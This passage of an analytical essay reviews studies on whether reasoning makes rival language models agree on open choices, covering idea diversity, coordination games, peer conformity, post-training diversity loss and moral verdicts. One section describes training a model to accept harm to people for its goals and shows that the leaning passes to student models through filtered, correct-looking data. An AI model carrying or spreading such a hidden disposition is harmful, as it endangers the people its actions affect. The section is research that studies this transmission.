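| Qwen3-8B, instant | 49.7% | 0.658 | 38.7% | 0.734 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 71.1% | 0.481 | 52.2% | 0.649 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, instant | 52.2% | 0.683 | 22.5% | 0.845 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking | 59.1% | 0.620 | 30.7% | 0.823 |

Thinking narrowed the range of ideas from both models, as the sharpening half of the view predicts. But both already favoured bridging, so the narrowing made them more alike. Based on the published counts, a random idea from Qwen and one from DeepSeek would share a kind of motivation about 35% of the time in instant mode. With thinking on, they would match on bridging alone 42% of the time (0.711 × 0.591). Both figures are for ideas from unrelated papers, so agreement on the same paper could be higher.

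Sharpening doesn't explain all of the movement. On the *Nature Communications* papers, 24.3% of Qwen's instant-mode ideas were about bridging, and the counts imply that at least 37% were about a missing explanation. With thinking on, bridging rose to 55.5% and became Qwen's most common type of idea. DeepSeek's most common method in instant mode was building a tool or system, at 33%, yet thinking increased its use of synthesis. In these cases, reasoning seems to have moved each model towards a shared pattern that differed from its own most common choice in instant mode.

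The narrowing wasn't uniform either. On the *Nature Communications* papers, thinking slightly increased the entropy of both models' methods, from 0.635 to 0.657 for Qwen and from 0.652 to 0.680 for DeepSeek. Narrower ideas also weren't necessarily worse. GPT-5.4-mini flagged 20.6% of Qwen's instant-mode ideas as superficial combinations of earlier work, but only 11.0% of its thinking-mode ideas.

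Each model wrote only one idea per paper, so entropy here measures variety across thousands of different questions, not how consistently a model would answer any one of them. The prompt may also have contributed, because its instructions were to write a motivation that would "synthesize the research gap". With more neutral wording, bridging remained the most common motivation for both models in instant mode, but that check does not show whether thinking made the models follow the original hint more closely.

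A study of simulated survey respondents suggests the opposite. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) gave three open-weight models varying amounts of information about each of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. The models then predicted each person's answers to 183 other questions. For each question with ordered or numerical answers, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones. A ratio below 1 means the simulated people are too alike.

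Reasoning moved this ratio towards 1, most clearly for Google's Gemma 4, where it rose from 0.83 to 0.93 (p = 0.004). Gemma 4 is also the only one of the three models for which Kinzinger and Hartmann used the same weights in both conditions, adding or removing an instruction to reason. For Qwen 3 and Ministral 3, they compared separate reasoning and non-reasoning versions, which also differ in training.

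The wider spread is consistent with sharpening because it is measured across simulated people. Reasoning might make a model surer that a retired teacher would answer 2 and a young welder 6. Its repeated answers for each person would then become more alike, while the gap between the two people's answers grew. Random variation could also have widened the spread, but it would have weakened the correlation between simulated and real answers. Gemma 4's correlation rose by 0.036, so at least part of the extra spread probably reflects real differences between people.

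These results count against the idea that reasoning only elaborates a model's starting preference. When the prompt describes a particular person and asks what they would say, reasoning seems to help the model depart from its default answer. The research task had no comparable target, since any promising idea would do, and both models fell back on a familiar formula. This difference might explain why the two studies' results differ, but the studies also used different tasks, measures and models.

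### Choosing the same option without communicating

Some open questions reward agreement. Suppose two players must each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if they name the same one. If they choose at random, they win 1% of the time. Game theory gives no reason to choose one number over another, because every match is equally good. But people do much better than chance by choosing numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points.

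Focal points are therefore a useful test of this view. No answer is correct in advance, but a model that reasons about what others will choose has a strong incentive to choose the same answer.

Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on questions from two earlier experiments with people, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham, with about 50 participants in each. Each experiment has 14 multiple-choice questions and three versions of the task:

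- "Pick" asks the player to choose any option.
- "Guess" asks the player to predict a partner's choice.
- "Coordinate" rewards both players if they choose the same option.

One Nottingham question offers a choice of Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. When people had to guess or coordinate, they overwhelmingly chose Saturday night.

The coordination index (CI) is the probability that two answers drawn at random from a group are the same. If nⱼ of the n answers choose option j, then:

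CI = Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Multiplying CI by the number of options gives the normalised coordination index (NCI). It is about 1 for random choice, and with five options its maximum is 5. If ten players split 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0 across five options, CI is (30 + 2)/90, or 0.36, and NCI is 1.78.

Aharon and colleagues asked each model every question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders of the options. The table gives the average NCI for people, for three 70B Llama models combined, and for two 72B Qwen models combined. None of these models is reasoning-trained.

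| Experiment and task | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

When they tried to coordinate, people's scores rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, while the models' scores rose by only 0.15 to 0.29. Most of the models' agreement was already there when they picked an option without trying to coordinate, so it probably comes more from shared habits than from thinking about a partner.

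Coordination worsened when Aharon and colleagues pooled the Llama and Qwen models with OpenAI's GPT-oss models, and people clearly did better than this mixed group at guessing and coordinating on the Nottingham questions. Models from a single family also coordinated substantially better than the mixed group. This supports the other half of the view, that models from different developers have partly different favourites, but comparing groups of models does not test what reasoning contributes.

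Aharon and colleagues tested whether more reasoning helps models coordinate, using GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. They expected it to help because earlier research suggested that it helps people. They found no clear evidence that it did, and in some cases higher effort made coordination worse. They never turned reasoning off, so the comparison shows only the effect of more reasoning in models that already reason.

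Aharon and colleagues compared runs of the same model at each level of effort, so NCI measured agreement within a model rather than between models. The result is therefore a fairly direct test of sharpening, and it is discouraging for that view. If extra reasoning concentrated the model's answers on a favourite, NCI should have risen with effort, but it did not.

The model's written reasoning suggests why it did not. GPT-oss-120B often produced increasingly elaborate arguments, then fell back on an arbitrary rule such as choosing the first option in the list. Models often justified this rule by saying that another language model would probably do the same. The rule would make sense if both players saw the same list, but the experiment shuffled the options without mentioning it in the prompt.

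The consequences are easy to calculate. Suppose that a model always chooses the first option, and that each of the three orders puts a different option first. Each of those options then receives 30 of the 90 answers:

CI = 3 × 30 × 29 / (90 × 89) ≈ 0.33

CI would be 1 with a single fixed order. More reasoning could therefore make a model's method more uniform while its answers still vary, so the NCI result is weaker evidence against sharpening than it appears.

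Other examples fit the view better. One question offers the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. Many people chose 2000, which stands out as the start of a new millennium, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list. When a prompt asked GPT-oss-120B to choose as someone from Nottingham would, it often chose 1978 at high effort, because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year. It also chose red from a list of colours because red is the club's colour.

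Aharon and colleagues call this overthinking. Yet copies of GPT-oss-120B that all reached 1978 by reasoning would coordinate perfectly with each other, and would fail only with partners that chose 2000 or 1979. If reasoning drives models apart, we would expect this kind of divergence, in which a longer argument leads one model to an answer that others would not think of. These are selected examples, though, and the experiment did not measure how often extra reasoning separated different models.

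Changing the prompt improved coordination more than increasing effort did. Telling the models to choose like people from Nottingham raised NCI on the question about times of the week to 4.74 in the "coordinate" task, because the models nearly always chose Saturday night. With this prompt, the mixed group did better than people across the Nottingham questions. The instruction specified some of what the original question had left open.

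Even a reasoning experiment on the mixed group could miss the divergence if it reported only the pooled index. Suppose two models with equal numbers of runs choose between two options and have opposite favourites. About half of all pairs of answers come from the same model and half from different models. If each model picks its favourite 60% of the time, answers from the same model match 52% of the time and answers from different models match 48% of the time, so pooled agreement is 50%. If reasoning raises each model's preference to 95%, those figures become about 90% and 10%, but pooled agreement is still 50%. A test of whether reasoning drives models apart therefore has to report agreement between different models separately.

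Aharon and colleagues also studied the Bargaining Table, a game in which players have partly conflicting interests. Two players independently assign each of several discs to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player receives its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value. The researchers matched GPT-oss's choices with those of 93 students from an earlier study.

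With no extra advice in the prompt, GPT-oss averaged a payoff of 28.2 at low reasoning effort, 28.3 at medium and 29.0 at high, while the human player averaged 24.9, 26.8 and 24.6. Model size mattered far more. The human player averaged 18.8 with GPT-oss-20B and 32.0 with GPT-oss-120B. Here too, extra reasoning brought no steady improvement, but the game involves coordination between people and models, so it cannot show whether two models would move apart.

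### When models can see one another's answers

Models that work together often see each other's answers, and they may converge by copying. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 open-weight models on nine sets of questions, ranging from comparing line lengths to logical deduction. Each model first answered alone, then saw seven supposed peers all give the same wrong answer.

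When the models had to answer directly, they abandoned their own answer for the peers' wrong one in 13.3% of trials. Prompting them to reason step by step reduced this to 6.7% (p = 0.0019). Llama-3.2-3B raised the direct-answer average by following the peers in 40.8% of trials, while no other model exceeded 16.9%.

Reasoning also made the models less sensitive to who the peers were. Soffer and colleagues labelled the peers as members of the model's own group or of another group, based on arbitrary colours, whether they were AI or human, or model family. In direct trials, models followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.7% of the time and one from another group 7.6% of the time. With chain-of-thought prompting, these rates fell to 8.1% and 5.6%.

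Every question in the experiment had one correct answer, so resisting the majority meant resisting a mistake. On such questions, reasoning might make models converge on the correct answer, as the accuracy argument predicts. On an open question, the same resistance could preserve disagreement that copying would have removed. Soffer and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qu, Fu and Hu, which found that chain of thought also makes models less willing to accept a correct consensus. If so, part of the effect is a general reluctance to follow others, which could carry over to questions with no correct answer.

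The effect on agreement might be modest. Suppose that, when alone, one model chooses A over B 95% of the time and another chooses B over A 95% of the time, and that both are then shown a unanimous majority for A. If each independently adopts the majority's answer with the 13.3% probability measured in direct trials, and otherwise answers as it would alone, they will agree about 20% of the time. At the 6.7% rate measured with chain of thought, they will agree about 15% of the time.

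## The case that training, not reasoning, settles the choice

On this view, training largely settles a model's answer. When the model reasons, it carries out or justifies a choice it was already likely to make. Two models would agree or disagree because of how their developers trained them, and turning reasoning on would do little to change that.

In one sense this is trivially true, because a chain of thought comes from the same trained weights as the answer. If r stands for a possible chain of thought, the probability that a model in thinking mode gives answer a is:

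P(a) = Σ P(r) × P(a | r)

For a given prompt, training determines both factors. The view is testable if it claims that this probability is close to the one in instant mode. A model whose first consideration sets the direction for the rest would meet this condition, even though the chain of thought decides the answer in each run. Frequent verdict flips would count against the view.

Models rarely change their verdicts in moral dilemmas, and a model's developer helps predict how it cooperates in games. Both findings fit the view that training, not reasoning, settles the choice, but the most detailed evidence comes from following one family of models through its training.

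### How training narrows a model's answers

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, each with about 7 billion parameters. Olmo's developers release a copy of the model from every stage of training. All the versions share a base model, which has learnt to continue text but not yet to behave as an assistant. From there, training follows one of three lines:

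- The Think line starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The examples are about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones, and reinforcement learning follows.
- The Instruct line has the same three stages but different data. Its fine-tuning starts from the fine-tuned Think model and uses about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces, drawn from a wider range of sources that includes several GPT models.
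- The RL-Zero line applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks, removed any chain of thought, and measured how much the final answers varied. Their main measure turns each answer into an embedding e and averages the distance between answers:

diversity = average of [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)] over all pairs of answers

A score of 0 means all the answers have the same embedding. The table shows how much diversity each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

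| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

A second measure, the Vendi score, estimates the effective number of different answers among the 16. It fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 at the end of the Think and Instruct lines. On a creative-writing task, the Think line's answers became more alike in meaning, with diversity falling from 0.54 to 0.20, even as its score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

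Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think line's steep early loss to its two teachers, whose traces cover a narrow range. The comparison with Instruct is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning began with a model that had already lost 62% of its diversity, so the 38% figure reflects a partial recovery. The two lines also ended in nearly the same place. The training data seem to have affected when the models lost diversity more than how much they lost, as the researchers say in their discussion, although they make a stronger claim in their abstract.

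The RL-Zero models show that reinforcement learning need not narrow a model's answers much, but they solved only 50% to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, while the final Think model solved 93%. Some of the variety in the base and RL-Zero models' answers came from mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 57% to 64% of the narrowing remained in mathematics, but less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a programming test.

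The mathematics results support a modest form of the view, in which training determines which answers a model can give and how often it gives them. Every version of Olmo 3, including the base model, solved 94% to 97% of the GSM8K problems at least once in 16 attempts, but the base model was right only 56% of the time on a single attempt. Post-training therefore mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already reach.

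The Think line narrowed even more on questions about values, which are closer to the choices at issue here. It lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, which includes contested topics, and 79% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. But similarly worded answers can reach opposite verdicts. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that judges whether one text contradicts another or follows from it. On PRISM, it found more contradiction than support among the final Think model's answers, and the reverse among Instruct's. The Think model might have been taking different sides in similar language, or it might have been incoherent, and the results don't show which. They show that the model discussed contested questions with much less variety, but not that it had settled on one side.

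### Removing the chain of thought

If reasoning had caused the narrowing, stopping the models from reasoning should have restored some variety. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting each of the Think models' replies with an empty thinking block, so the models went straight to their answers.

Without chain of thought, accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 points on both geometry and HumanEval. Diversity of meaning changed little on nearly every task at all three stages of training. It rose by 0.046 on creative writing and by 0.025 on an instruction-following test, both small compared with the diversity lost in training. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights, and that chain of thought makes the model more reliable without making its answers more or less varied.

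The result rules out a simple account in which a model has a wide range of answers and its chain of thought temporarily restricts them. But it does not show that reasoning has no effect on the choice. A model could answer A 95% of the time in instant mode and B 95% of the time in thinking mode. Its answers would vary equally little in both modes, even though its usual answer had changed. The large falls in accuracy mean that many of Olmo's answers did change.

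The main measure also seems to have missed changes of this kind. On GSM8K, suppressing the chain of thought left diversity of meaning the same, but the classifier's contradiction score rose from 0.70 to 0.87. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the rise to the model producing a variety of wrong answers. Two solutions that differ only in the final number can have almost identical embeddings, and so can two moral arguments that differ only in their verdict.

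Suppressing reasoning is also unnatural for these models. Qwen3's developers trained it to answer after an empty thinking block, but Olmo's Think models learnt to reason first. The Think models may therefore behave differently with an empty block than a model built to answer directly would. All the results come from one family of 7B models, and a larger model, or one trained to use both modes, could respond differently.

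### Models that learn from the same teachers

The Olmo study measures variety within a model, so it is only indirect evidence about whether different developers' models agree. If fine-tuning concentrates a model's answers on those of its teacher models, companies that use traces from the same few teachers may end up with models that favour the same answers, while companies that use different teachers, or different data about which responses people prefer, may end up with models that disagree. Turning reasoning on would not change either result much.

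In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) provide direct evidence that students can inherit a leaning from a teacher. They made two altered copies of Qwen3-32B by training it on 22 short scenarios. One copy became more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal, and the other more inclined to avoid it. In ManagerBench, a test in which a model must choose between pursuing its operational goal and avoiding a risk of harm to people, the first copy avoided harm in 25% of the scenarios and the second in 56%, compared with 51% for the unaltered model. Their scores on general tests of ability hardly differed.

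All three teachers then answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers, on questions unrelated to safety, and used them to fine-tune smaller models from other families or generations. The table shows how often two of these students avoided harm in ManagerBench.

| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Unaltered teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
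| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

With the same teacher, the two students differ by 1 to 7 percentage points. Switching from the harm-accepting to the harm-avoiding teacher moves each student by more than 23 points. For this disposition, the choice of teacher mattered more than the choice between the two base models. All these students reasoned step by step before choosing, so reasoning did not remove the disposition, although the comparison does not show whether reasoning weakened it.

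Similar rates do not guarantee agreement in particular cases. If the two students of the unaltered teacher chose independently, they would agree on only about half of the scenarios. The leaning also passed on more weakly when Tang and Yen used Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as the teacher instead, and in that experiment the three Granite students barely differed.

The leaning seems to pass from teacher to student partly through small word choices. Tang and Yen identified the positions where the two altered teachers would have written different next tokens. These made up about 2% of the text and were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving them out of training reduced the gap between the two Granite students from 23 points to 10, and between the two Qwen students from 28 to 20. Paraphrasing the answers with another model did not remove the effect. A developer who checks training data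 for correct answers and objectionable content could therefore still pass on a teacher's disposition to the student.

But Tang and Yen made their teachers differ on purpose, and the teachers that companies actually use may differ less, or in ways that are harder to pass on to students. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) reports that 20 students of one teacher gave very similar answers, but all 20 had the same starting weights and training data, which rival companies' models would not. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that even a successful student can differ substantially from its teacher in the probability it assigns to each answer, depending on the training data and method.

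Preference training can also drive models apart, even when they train on similar data. Tang and Yen gave some of the students a round of DPO on general safety preferences, using the same kind of data for each. Before this, the Qwen and Granite students of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm at nearly the same rate, 31% and 28%. Afterwards, the rates were 39% and 66%. Different preference data may well drive models apart too.

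*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked how Llama 3 and Qwen3 models acquired values during training. Fine-tuning generally established a model's values, and later preference training rarely realigned them. Tang and Yen's student models likewise still differed by teacher after DPO. But Granite's jump from 28% to 66% shows that preference training can sometimes change a model's choices substantially. *Value Drifts* also found that different preference-training algorithms led to different values even with the same data, so knowing which data two companies used is not enough to predict whether their models will agree.

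### Similar answers from rival companies

Companies rarely disclose their training data, so it is hard to say how much commercial models learned from the same teacher models. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) estimated distillation, meaning training on another model's outputs, by measuring how similar models' responses were and whether trick prompts could make a model confuse its identity. It concluded that most of the models it tested were highly distilled, with Claude, Doubao and Gemini among the exceptions. Both measures are indirect, and the models are now old.

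For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests. The average similarity between the embeddings of two models' responses to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which averaged 0.81, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a phone case. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or contamination with other models' outputs as possible causes, but they did not test either, nor did they switch reasoning on and off.

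A score of 0.71 is weaker evidence of shared ideas than it seems. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured the similarity of responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. The median was between 0.70 and 0.72, so the lowest averages in *Artificial Hivemind* are about what we would expect from models with different ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* had instead compared its scores with those of responses to unrelated requests, which are only 0.1 to 0.2.

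Some convergence remains under the better baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the responses from 43 of the original study's models and in 80.5% of those from 15 newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. At the lower rate, two responses picked at random would both mention a river about 65% of the time. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a usable sample of human answers. Models trained on human writing could reproduce a common human preference without learning it from one another.

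Schaeffer and colleagues also challenge the idea that only new training can restore variety. They reworded the request for a metaphor in five ways and tried each on 12 topics. The most effective versions told the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to work out what most language models would say and then choose something else. Among responses that could be sorted by idea, these versions cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and more responses could not be sorted.

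According to the Olmo study's abstract, changes at answer time cannot by themselves restore the lost diversity. But the experiment behind that conclusion tested only one such change, removing the chain of thought. Training sets how likely each answer is for a given prompt, and a different prompt can make another answer more likely.

### Similar representations, different processing

Models can also resemble one another internally. The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that as models improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, which might suggest that their choices should also converge. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) tested how far the resemblance goes in 16 open-weight models from eight families, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness.

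They recorded each model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a problem, and compared pairs of models with centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are the two models' mean-centred activations, with one row per problem. CKA approaches 1 when problems with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other.

Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They describe this as a gap between encoding the question and generating the answer, where "generation" refers to later layers in a single pass through the network. The models did not write out any reasoning between the two measurements, so the gap is not direct evidence about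 chains of thought.

The result is consistent with models representing a question in similar ways and then, because of their different training, turning it into an answer differently. But the size of the gap depends on how one divides the layers, since another analysis in the same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers. The similarity between representations may also not come from training. Models with random, untrained weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so much of the similarity comes from the networks' shared design.

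Similar internal representations are also a poor guide to whether two models will choose alike, with or without reasoning. Across a range of middle layers, the average CKA, a measure of representational similarity, was 0.951 when two models gave different answers and 0.906 when they gave the same one. Usama and Chang found that, except in mathematics, models' representations were most similar on problems that most of the models got wrong.

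### Changing the developer or changing the reasoning setting

If training matters more than reasoning, a model in instant mode should behave more like the same model in thinking mode than like another developer's model. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) allows a rough comparison. Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared each of 18 model configurations from eight developers with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in thinking mode on simulated customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight.

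Some steps in these tasks are compulsory. For example, no model can cancel a booking without the cancellation tool. Yang and colleagues therefore looked separately at optional tools, which some successful models used and others skipped. A model might, for instance, look up a reservation again before cancelling it. Two models agree on an optional tool if both use it or both skip it. The overall score for tool use also covers habits such as checking a change afterwards. A language model rated the similarity of the wording from 1 to 5.

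| Compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Optional tools | Tool use overall | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, instant | 79.1% | 84.3% | 3.87 |
| Kimi-K2, thinking | 82.6% | 82.7% | 3.65 |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.4% | 80.3% | 3.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 78.1% | 77.6% | 3.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, instant | 72.4% | 75.1% | 3.40 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 76.1% | 2.70 |

In overall tool use and wording, Claude's instant mode was closer to its thinking mode than any other developer's model was, as this view predicts. But on the optional tools, which come closest here to a free choice, Kimi-K2 and GLM-4.6 matched Claude's thinking mode more often than Claude's instant mode did. For that kind of choice, switching off reasoning changed Claude's behaviour at least as much as replacing Claude with either of those models.

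Yang and colleagues suspect that Kimi-K2 inherited habits from Claude. Similarity alone cannot prove this, but they showed that such inheritance is possible by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on 200 records of Claude completing tasks. The model's similarity to Claude in tool use rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek-R1 fell from 0.64 to 0.59.

Reasoning had no consistent effect on how closely other models matched Claude. DeepSeek-V3.1 agreed with Claude on optional tools 5.7 percentage points more often in thinking mode than in instant mode. ByteDance's Doubao 1.6 agreed with Claude 76.7% of the time on its low reasoning setting, 76.9% on medium and 68.5% on high. Every comparison was with Claude in thinking mode, so the figures do not measure whether two models agree more when both reason than when neither does.

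## Contested moral judgements with reasoning off and on

The three views make different predictions about moral dilemmas that divide models. If reasoning brings models together even where no answer is correct, a 3–2 split among five models should tend to become 4–1 or unanimous when they all reason. If reasoning builds on each model's starting preference, the split should persist, and each model should give its own verdict more consistently. If training settles the choice, few verdicts should change.

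Madur came closest to testing these predictions, by comparing the verdicts of five models from rival developers with reasoning on and off.

### Five models and 100 scenarios

Madur wrote 100 scenarios for the April 2026 experiment. They include 15 trolley-type problems, 25 cases about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, 10 cases in two wordings each, 10 cases in three versions each that change details about the people involved, and 10 policy dilemmas on subjects such as predictive policing. No panel of ethicists checked the scenarios, but the comparison uses only the models' verdicts and doesn't require correct answers.

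Each model answered every scenario three times in each mode, and the majority answer counted as its verdict. Models were asked for a verdict, a confidence rating, two or three sentences of reasons and the principle applied. They were also asked to pick an ethical framework from a list of six, such as utilitarian (judging acts by their outcomes) or deontological (judging them by duties and rights).

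| Model | Average reasoning tokens per call | Verdict flips | Changes of framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Overall agreement hardly changed, with an alpha of 0.78 in instant mode and 0.79 in thinking mode. But all five models already agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios in instant mode, so agreement on the other 21 could have changed without showing in the overall figure.

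Five models form ten pairs, of which six agree in a 4–1 split and four in a 3–2 split. On the 21 disputed cases, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 in instant mode to 6.7 in thinking mode. Agreement rose on ten cases, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. Alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.36, so the data are compatible with no change. Four of the 79 cases that were unanimous in instant mode split in thinking mode, with a different model dissenting in each.

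Madur describes an alpha of 0.08 as close to chance, but this doesn't mean the models answered at random. At least one of the five models dissented on every case, which limits how high alpha can be. Even if every case had split 4–1, 40% of pairs of models would have disagreed. Chance alone produces about 50% disagreement when the two verdicts are equally common, so alpha could not have exceeded about 0.2.

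### Which verdicts moved

Madur's discussion includes ticking-bomb torture, gene editing, autonomous weapons and predictive policing among the disputed cases, but none of them is on the published list. The only policy dilemma on that list is about racing to build more capable AI at the expense of safety, so all five models agreed on the other nine policy dilemmas in instant mode. Because they agreed without a chain of thought, on questions with no settled answer, the likelier cause is something their training had in common.

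Some disputes separated American from Chinese models. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini answered "permissible" in cases about desecrating a flag and trading in body parts, while DeepSeek and Qwen answered "not permissible". Other disputes did not follow this split. In a case that sets a child against adults, Claude and GPT-5.5 gave one answer, while Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen gave the other.

The published flip rates work out to about 25 flips. Four of these were in cases where the models had been unanimous, so about 21 were in disputed cases. Reasoning therefore changed about 20% of the models' verdicts on disputed cases and 1% on unanimous ones.

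Gemini changed its verdict only once when reasoning was turned on, in one of the four cases that stopped being unanimous. It must therefore have kept its verdict on all 21 disputed cases, including its approval of pushing the stranger off the footbridge. This means a disputed case could become unanimous only if every model that disagreed with Gemini adopted its verdict. Claude also changed its verdict only once, and in instant mode it had disagreed with Gemini on all five disputed trolley-type cases, so reasoning can have made at most one of those five unanimous.

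The results on the trolley disputes thus largely fit the training view. Outside these disputes, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Qwen changed enough verdicts to count against a strict version of that view, and they moved towards the other models more often than away from them. The experiment cannot test sharpening, because each model's three answers almost always matched even in instant mode. Madur had set the sampling temperature to zero for Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen, so these models chose their most probable next token each time.

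### Why disputed cases drift back towards agreement

Part of the narrowing on the disputed cases is probably regression towards the mean, caused by how Madur selected them. A case entered this group if at least one model dissented in instant mode. Some of those dissents will have been accidents, in which a model with no firm leaning happened to choose the other side, and some of these accidents disappear when the models answer again. Unanimous cases start with all ten pairs of models agreeing, so they can only lose agreement.

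Suppose that all five models lean the same way on every case, but each gives the opposite verdict 5% of the time, independently of the others. All five will agree in about 77% of cases (0.95⁵ + 0.05⁵). The other 23% will look disputed, with an average of 5.8 of the ten pairs of models agreeing. If a researcher repeats the measurement without changing anything, any two models will agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, whether or not the case looked disputed the first time.

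The table compares this example with Madur's results. All the figures are average numbers of agreeing pairs out of ten.

| Cases | Example, first measurement | Example, repeated | Madur, instant | Madur, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous at first | 10 | 9.05 | 10 | 9.8 |
| Disputed at first | 5.8 | 9.05 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| All 100 | 9.05 | 9.05 | 9.0 | 9.1 |

In the example, agreement on the disputed cases rises by more than three pairs even though reasoning plays no part. Agreement on Madur's disputed cases rose by much less, which suggests that most of those disagreements were lasting differences between the models.

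The bottom row avoids the problem because nobody chose the 100 scenarios based on the models' answers. With reasoning on, the disputed cases gained 26 agreeing pairs and the unanimous cases lost 16, for a net gain of about 10 pairs out of 1,000, or one percentage point.

One could instead select the cases on which the models disagreed with reasoning on. Madur's averages and counts imply that six or seven of the originally disputed cases became unanimous with reasoning on. That leaves 18 or 19 disputed cases, including the four that were disputed only with reasoning on. On those 18 or 19 cases, the models averaged 5.2 to 5.5 agreeing pairs with reasoning on and 6.2 to 6.3 with it off. A researcher who had started from these cases could have reported that turning reasoning off reduces disagreement.

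Random sampling can't account for many accidental verdicts, because each model's three verdicts in a given mode matched on at least 93 of the 100 scenarios. But an irrelevant change to the question can also alter a close verdict. Two of the disputed cases, one about a friend's fraud and one about a transplant, also appeared in a second wording, on which all five models agreed. In instant mode, rewording a case changed a model's verdict in 2 of 50 comparisons (4%). Switching reasoning on changed about 5% of verdicts, so its effect was about as large as that of rewording. A second instant-mode run with reworded questions would give a fairer baseline for the disputed cases.

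The same caution applies to Madur's finding that reasoning makes models more even-handed. Ten cases had three versions each. In instant mode, DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts across the versions of three cases, GPT-5.5 and Qwen of two each, and Claude and Gemini of one each. With reasoning on, each model was inconsistent on one case. No model's count fell by more than two, and the models with the most inconsistencies had the most room to improve.

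Some inconsistencies are justified. In one case with three versions, DeepSeek excused theft by an unemployed parent with hungry children and by a working-class parent whose pay was late, but not by a middle-class professional who simply didn't pay. Need is a reasonable basis for that distinction. None of the three versions is on the list of disputed cases, so all five models must have made the same distinction.

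### How much reasoning took place

The amount of reasoning in thinking mode varied widely between models. Qwen used 80 times as many reasoning tokens as Claude, which averaged 33. Claude's reasoning was probably shorter than the two or three sentences of reasons that the prompt requested in both modes, so its 1% flip rate is weak evidence of what longer reasoning would do.

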